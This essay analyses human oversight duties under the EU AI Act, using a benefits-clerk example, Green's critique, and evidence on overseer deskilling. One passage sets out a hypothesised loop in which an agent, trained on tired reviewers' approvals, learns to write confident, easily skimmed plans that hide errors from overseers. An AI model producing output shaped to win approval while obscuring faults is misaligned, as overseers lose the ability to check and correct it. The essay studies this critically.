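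Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Omnibus also softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, whereas before they had to ensure that staff knew enough about it.

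Once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal requirement. In May 2026, Data Protection Report counted three standards in draft and found most of the others still in preparation. The German standards body DIN then published a draft on human oversight on 7 August and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN describes the draft as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may be less useful to an office deciding how many cases to give each employee.

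The final standard could largely determine what "effective" oversight means in practice, so it matters who writes it and how. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Commission had been asked to make that process more open. The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on applying both articles. Some national guidance already exists, including a guideline on Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA.

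### A clerk with fifty refusals a day

The compliance company Secure Privacy lists benefit eligibility among the AI Act's high-risk uses. Suppose a clerk at a benefits office reviews claims that an AI system recommends refusing. The income limit is €1,200 a month. One applicant earns €900 a month but received €600 in back pay in March, and the system treats March's total of €1,500 as her normal income. The clerk's screen shows "monthly income €1,500" and a recommendation to refuse.

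Each of the five abilities depends on conditions in the office:

| Ability | Attention and time | Information and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Know the system's limits and spot anomalies | Time to compare many claims, since one odd result proves little | Error rates for different kinds of claim |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Alertness that survives a long run of correct recommendations | Feedback about mistakes she has approved |
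| Interpret the output | Time to open the payslips | A screen that shows where the €1,500 came from |
| Override it | Time to write up her reasons | Authority to pay the claim, and no penalty for disagreeing often |
| Stop the system | Enough attention to spare from single claims to see a general fault | Access to the control, and another way to process claims meanwhile |

Lack of time alone can cause the reviewer to miss errors. If she has seven hours for 50 claims, she has 8.4 minutes for each. If a proper check of the documents takes 20 minutes, she can check only 21 claims. Suppose one of the day's 50 recommendations is wrong, and she chooses which claims to check at random. Even if she never makes a mistake in a check, she has a 42 percent chance (21 in 50) of finding the error.

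Neither article sets a caseload. A regulator might interpret "necessary support" to include enough time, but a deployer could dispute this. The provider could also help by listing the last six months' pay on the screen, where the clerk would see five months at €900 and one at €1,500. If that cut the check to five minutes, she could do all 50 in just over four hours. This would probably protect applicants better than a warning about automation bias, but only against errors the provider had anticipated.

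### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight that most of the policies assume, because they are poor at judging an algorithm's recommendations and at deciding when to override them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems. Agencies and vendors that might otherwise have to defend a faulty algorithm can point to the employee who checks it.

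Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it.

His claim about human ability is well supported, although "cannot" is too strong. Reviewers in the coding experiments missed most silent defects but resolved 39 percent of them. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows how many agencies would have given up their algorithms if they couldn't promise human review.

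The AI Act avoids part of the problem. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 don't let a provider escape high-risk status by putting a person in the process. The provider must still meet the other requirements, and Article 14 treats oversight as a protection against the risks that remain once those are met. But Article 14 does not expressly require testing with real overseers. Morey and colleagues criticise it for this kind of omission, and propose testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. The benefits office could do this by giving clerks a normal caseload with some known errors in it and counting how many they find. That would supply much of the evidence Green wants, though Morey and colleagues concede that such tests are slow and expensive.

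### What oversight can do besides catching errors

One defence of oversight rules is that they help people challenge decisions, as well as helping to catch mistakes. An applicant who has been refused needs to know that a system was involved, and needs someone with the authority to review and reverse the decision. Article 26 requires that the applicant be told about the system, and Article 14 requires a system whose output people can reverse. A clerk who is a poor monitor can still review appeals well, because the applicant points out which claim to examine and why it is wrong, though many people never appeal.

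Oversight also supports accountability, since a deployer has to keep records and assign someone to oversee the system. Holding that person accountable is fair only if she has real control. Otherwise she may become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system she had no practical way to check.

The power to stop a system may be the strongest part of the defence. If the back-pay error affects one claim every day, the clerk has a 42 percent chance of finding it each day and a 93 percent chance of finding it at least once in five days (1 − 0.58⁵). One discovery could be enough for the office to suspend the system or correct the rule. If the system ran unchanged all week, the office would wrongly refuse about three of the five affected applicants on average. The office also has to collect its clerks' corrections, because if twenty clerks each fix a claim without reporting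 it, nobody learns that they found the same fault.

An overseer who misses most errors can still catch a fault that repeats, but offers little protection against one that happens once. Green's proposal is compatible with this defence of oversight. An agency could keep the stop button and the right to a second look without claiming that its clerks make an inaccurate system safe.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

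Green's critique takes people's abilities as they are. Mitchell and colleagues argue that these abilities get worse, because people who hand work to agents get less practice at the thinking that oversight requires. Newcomers may never acquire the skill in the first place. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop:

1. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training.
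3. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.
4. The next overseer finds it harder to notice what is wrong.

Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't show that it has occurred. Some of their evidence concerns people who use AI rather than oversee it. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that reviewing an agent's work for a year makes someone a worse reviewer.

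The best-known evidence of skill loss at work comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopies. The system highlights possible polyps on the screen while the doctor moves the camera. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

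This would be expected if the doctors had come to rely on the highlighting. But the study was observational, and the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so anything else that changed between the two periods, including the mix of patients, could have contributed. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those with AI, and hurried doctors may find less. Detection with AI was 25.3 percent, also below the earlier rate without it. Perhaps the doctors' skill had declined so much that the AI didn't make up for it, but a change in patients or workload could also explain this.

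The result is a reason to take skill loss seriously, but it is weaker evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' particular claim. The doctors were still doing the whole procedure by hand, with help on one part, whereas someone overseeing an agent may do none of the task. The overseer could therefore lose more skill, but the study can't show that. Three months is also too short to tell whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse with practice.

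### Friction, planted errors, rotation and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, some for developers and others for organisations that use agents. Some evidence supports several of these, though it comes mostly from older kinds of automation.

Deliberate friction makes the person think before accepting an output. The clerk might have to record her own decision before the system shows its recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. Researchers have tried such measures with AI systems that give advice, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce overreliance. Friction also takes time. If the clerk needs 20 minutes to reach her own decision, the office would have to cut her caseload from 50 to 21, or she would soon start entering guesses.

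Planted errors would show whether an overseer is still paying attention, and someone who missed one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Nobody seems to have shown that planted errors keep people effective at reviewing agents' work over months. A benefits office would need a reliable way to remove the errors before they reached an applicant.

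Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Mitchell and colleagues cite the experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which ten minutes of manual work improved later monitoring. But the Polish centres were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when detection fell. If lost skill caused the fall, alternating did not prevent it, and organisations may need separate practice with feedback.

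Role separation assigns oversight to someone who doesn't benefit when the output is approved. A clerk with a daily target for closed claims has a reason to agree with the system, as does a developer who wants to finish quickly. Mitchell and colleagues base this proposal on an argument about incentives and report no trial of it with AI agents. One drawback is that a separate reviewer doesn't know what the developer meant by her request and has to find out.

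Organisations could also watch for signs of declining oversight, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, a clerk could inflate her recorded review time by leaving a file open while she makes coffee. They also propose two new checks, which are whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. Both still need testing, as does their main recommendation to use several of these measures together.
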